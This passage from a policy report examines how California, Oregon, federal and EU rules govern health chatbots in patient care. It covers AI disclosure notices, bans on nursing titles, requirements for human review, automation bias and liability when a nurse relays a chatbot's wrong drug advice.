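reports = *N* × *h* × *d* × *a* × *r*

Here *d* is the share of harms that are detected, *a* the share of detected harms traced to AI, and *r* the share of traced harms reported. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chatbot uses a year and one in 1,000 causes harm, which makes 100 cases. If staff detect half of these, trace a fifth of the detected harms to AI and report half of the traced harms, the hospital will record five incidents. Now suppose a second hospital has the same tool and the same 100 cases, but labels all AI-written text, so staff trace four-fifths of the detected harms. It will record 20 incidents and appear four times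 as dangerous as the first hospital, despite being more careful.

The VA had no such labels, and its reporting system had no category for AI until the inspectors intervened. A doctor who found a wrong dose in an old note could not tell whether a colleague or a chatbot had written it. A small number of reports from the VA would therefore not have shown that harm was rare.

News stories are even less representative. Reporters widely cover a chatbot's suggestion to take heroin but not its omission of a drug from a medicines list, although omissions may be far more common. People testing a chatbot also prompted several of the best-known answers, so their screenshots show that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

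### Telling patients that AI wrote a message

California has the most detailed American rules on health chatbots among the states covered here. Its disclosure law, AB 3030, has applied since 1 January 2025, as *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) reports. The text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The form of the notice depends on the medium:

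- a letter or email must carry it prominently at the beginning
- an online chat or a video must display it throughout
- a phone agent must speak it at both the start and the end of the call

Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed". A nurse who reads an AI draft in the patient portal and sends it therefore doesn't have to mention the AI.

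Evidence on automation bias suggests that reading a draft often doesn't make it the nurse's own message, which weakens the case for this exemption. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed the planted errors in two-thirds of the drafts that contained them. All of those drafts would have qualified for the exemption. The law also sets no minimum length for a review, so ten seconds is enough.

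The text also does not say when the review has to happen. At Sankara Eye Hospital in India, patients received CataractBot's answers in seconds and a doctor checked them hours later. A Californian hospital that copied this system probably could not claim the exemption when the patient read the answer, though the wording does not settle the point. The safe course would be to label the answer first and add the doctor's approval afterwards, as Sankara did.

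AB 3030 applies to healthcare providers, not to everyone who gives health advice. It would not have required Reddit or a peer-support service like Koko to label anything, because neither is a clinic.

### Professional titles

A second Californian law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), signed in October 2025, bars AI from using any term, letters or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The ban covers advertising as well as the chatbot's own words, and it applies to both developers and the organisations that deploy their products. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other professionals enforce the law and can ask a court to stop violations.

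The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said it would let people clearly distinguish a trusted member of their care team from an automated chatbot. A bot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" would plainly break the law. The statute doesn't address the phrase "AI nurse", which is harder to classify because it discloses that patients aren't dealing with a person but still suggests that something with a nurse's training is looking after them.

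Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars AI from using eight specified titles or their abbreviations, including registered nurse (RN), licensed practical nurse (LPN), nurse practitioner (NP) and certified nursing assistant (CNA). The law is narrower than many descriptions of it. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that Travis Nelson, a state representative and nurse, proposed it after nurses became alarmed at a company's AI program costing $9 an hour. His original bill would have stopped any "nonhuman entity" from using the title "nurse", but the Senate replaced that word with the list of titles. The governor signed the bill on 24 June 2025, according to Bill Sponsor (2025).

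Oregon's law bars a company from selling an "AI RN" but doesn't appear to stop it from selling an "AI nurse". The official digest printed above the bill still includes the statement that a nonhuman entity "may not call itself a nurse or similar title", which probably explains why people think the ban is broader. Few patients know the difference between an RN and an LPN, and "nurse" is the word most likely to mislead them.

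### What AI may do without a professional

The work a chatbot does matters more than its title. California already allows only licensed humans to practise medicine, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients by itself, though doctors may use it as a tool. A new law, AB 1979, extends this idea to other licensed professions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, but as of early December it is not yet in force. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

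The human review requirement in California's AB 1979 became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April draft and CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) together show the changes.

| Version | What a hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Not use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgement |
| April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI, and that a professional exercises independent judgement before approving it |
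| Final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement |

The April wording would have required a nurse to use her judgement, while the final wording requires the hospital to make sure that she can. A nurse who has to approve 40 AI summaries in an hour is arguably still able to judge each one, even though she has no time to do it. A regulator might decide that such a workload is not a "reasonable step", but this is untested.

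The April draft also counted patient education, including instructions after discharge, as a clinical decision. The Medical Board of California's analysis of the July version no longer includes the list of clinical decisions. Instead, the final law forbids hospitals to let AI "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. This could cover a phone agent that explains medicines after an operation, depending on what California counts as nursing. It clearly doesn't cover booking an appointment, but it might cover sorting callers by the urgency of their symptoms.

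AB 1979 also brings health chatbots under the state's medical privacy law, whose rules on selling and sharing information previously covered them less clearly. But AB 1979 defines a health chatbot as one that its maker markets for health services. Many people describe their symptoms to general-purpose assistants, and a company that never advertises its assistant for health could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

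A companion law, SB 503, requires developers to tell hospitals how they evaluated a decision-support system, what types of data they trained it on, and where it may work less well for some groups of patients. Reed Smith's lawyers expect hospitals to welcome the disclosures because developers are now generally unwilling to share this information.

At the federal level, the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, but a general-purpose chatbot may still fall outside the device rules because its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Carmen Comsti of the California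 Nurses Association said that many AI tools now entering hospitals don't necessarily receive the kind of analysis the FDA gives devices.

The federal exemption, like California's disclosure law, is based on the assumption that a professional who can check an answer will do so. A tool can therefore avoid regulatory review because a nurse is expected to check its answers, even if she has no time to do so during her shift.

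The European Union first regulates the product itself, through medical device assessment. ChatGPT had no such assessment when Swedish doctors were using it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Unlike the duty in California's law, this one isn't limited to healthcare providers. Stricter duties for AI in medical devices, including human oversight, will apply later.

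### Who is liable when a nurse follows a chatbot

PEACH's error in Singapore is a useful test of the rules on responsibility. Suppose a Californian nurse asks her hospital's chatbot how long before surgery a patient should stop taking empagliflozin. It answers "one day", but the correct answer is three. If she passes this on and the patient becomes seriously ill, there are three possible defendants.

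The nurse is responsible for the care she gives. The California medical board defines the standard for doctors as the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in the same circumstances, and courts judge nurses similarly against other nurses. Relying on a chatbot's answer is not a complete defence, but it may matter whether a careful nurse would have doubted the answer, whether this nurse could see its source, and whether her employer had told her to rely on it.

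As her employer, the hospital will usually be liable for her negligence. The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was careless because it chose an unsuitable tool or gave nurses no time to check it. In PEACH's case, the hospital's own guideline did not name the drug.

The developer could be liable for a defective product or for negligence, but American courts have not settled how product liability law applies to text generated by an AI model. The developer could argue that the nurse's failure to correct the answer was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the original mistake and the injury. If a court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. A hospital facing a claim over its choice of tool could make the same argument.

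A Californian bill, AB 2575, would have removed this defence. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), nobody who developed, selected or deployed a decision-support system could have escaped liability by blaming a worker for not overriding it. A court could still have found the nurse partly at fault. The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing staff solely for overriding AI or solely for relying on it.

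Its author, Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that workers can take the blame if they accept a wrong recommendation, and that their employer may punish them if they reject one. Neither her account nor the Assembly's analysis names a nurse who lost a job or a licence this way, so the harm is still mostly feared rather than recorded. But following a recommendation is usually safer for a nurse, even when she doubts it. If she overrides a correct one, she has to explain why she broke with her employer's chosen system, whereas if she follows a wrong one, she has done what everyone expected and the error may never come to light.

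Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac for Nonalgorithmic, reports his objection that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. This is a fair criticism of the retaliation provision, but his message did not discuss the liability provision, which courts would have applied instead of the commissioner. Because of the veto, the superseding-cause defence remains available, and nobody knows how often it will succeed against a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice.

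A revised EU directive may soon make it easier for patients to claim compensation from developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim without proving that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients still have to show that the program was defective and caused the injury, and national law still governs negligence claims against nurses and hospitals.

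### Whether disclosure and human review are enough

Disclosure would not have prevented the failures at Reddit or NEDA, because NEDA's Tessa was openly a chatbot and Reddit promotes Reddit Answers as an AI product. A notice helps patients decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't help them identify which answer is wrong. California also requires the notice to explain how to reach a person, which gets less attention but may be more useful than the disclosure itself.

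Nurses' unions want stronger protection for human review, but they also doubt that it is as dependable as hospitals assume. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients". As the last people to see an answer, nurses are also the easiest to blame when an error gets through, and the union fears that companies will make scapegoats of them.

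The Assembly's analysts supported the doubts about clinician review with figures from Jabbour's experiment on biased AI advice. Clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI, 76% to 78% with a well-designed model and 62% with a systematically biased one. Clinicians who reviewed the biased model's advice were therefore less accurate than they would have been alone. The models read X-rays, so the figures don't transfer to chatbots, but they are evidence against any rule that treats a clinician's presence as a sufficient safeguard.

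Hospitals and doctors' groups mostly replied that AB 2575 would have done too much. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* objects that a hospital could not have acted against a worker who overrode the software, even if a patient was harmed. Ortega answered that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, and she planned an amendment to clarify that employers could discipline staff for other reasons. A larger coalition complained that the bill treated simple medication alerts like the newest AI. The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing and for getting data on every system from its suppliers.

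Clinicians who use these tools disagree less than their organisations do. Sarah Rahman, a doctor and the chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, told Capitol Weekly that an AI scribe frees her attention for patients. She agreed with the aim of AB 2575 but thought it wrong to regulate low-risk and high-risk tools together. An emergency doctor at Kaiser Permanente also valued the scribe, but usually had to correct a few things and often wanted to delete much of what it suggested about diagnosis.

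Rahman's distinction is sensible, but the VA's experience suggests that regulators should apply it to the task rather than the product, because the same chat window can shorten an email and summarise a patient's drug history. Bihorac asks what conditions clinicians need to be independent in practice. AB 1979 doesn't specify how much time a nurse must have to check an answer, and Newsom vetoed the bill that contained the explicit protection against retaliation.
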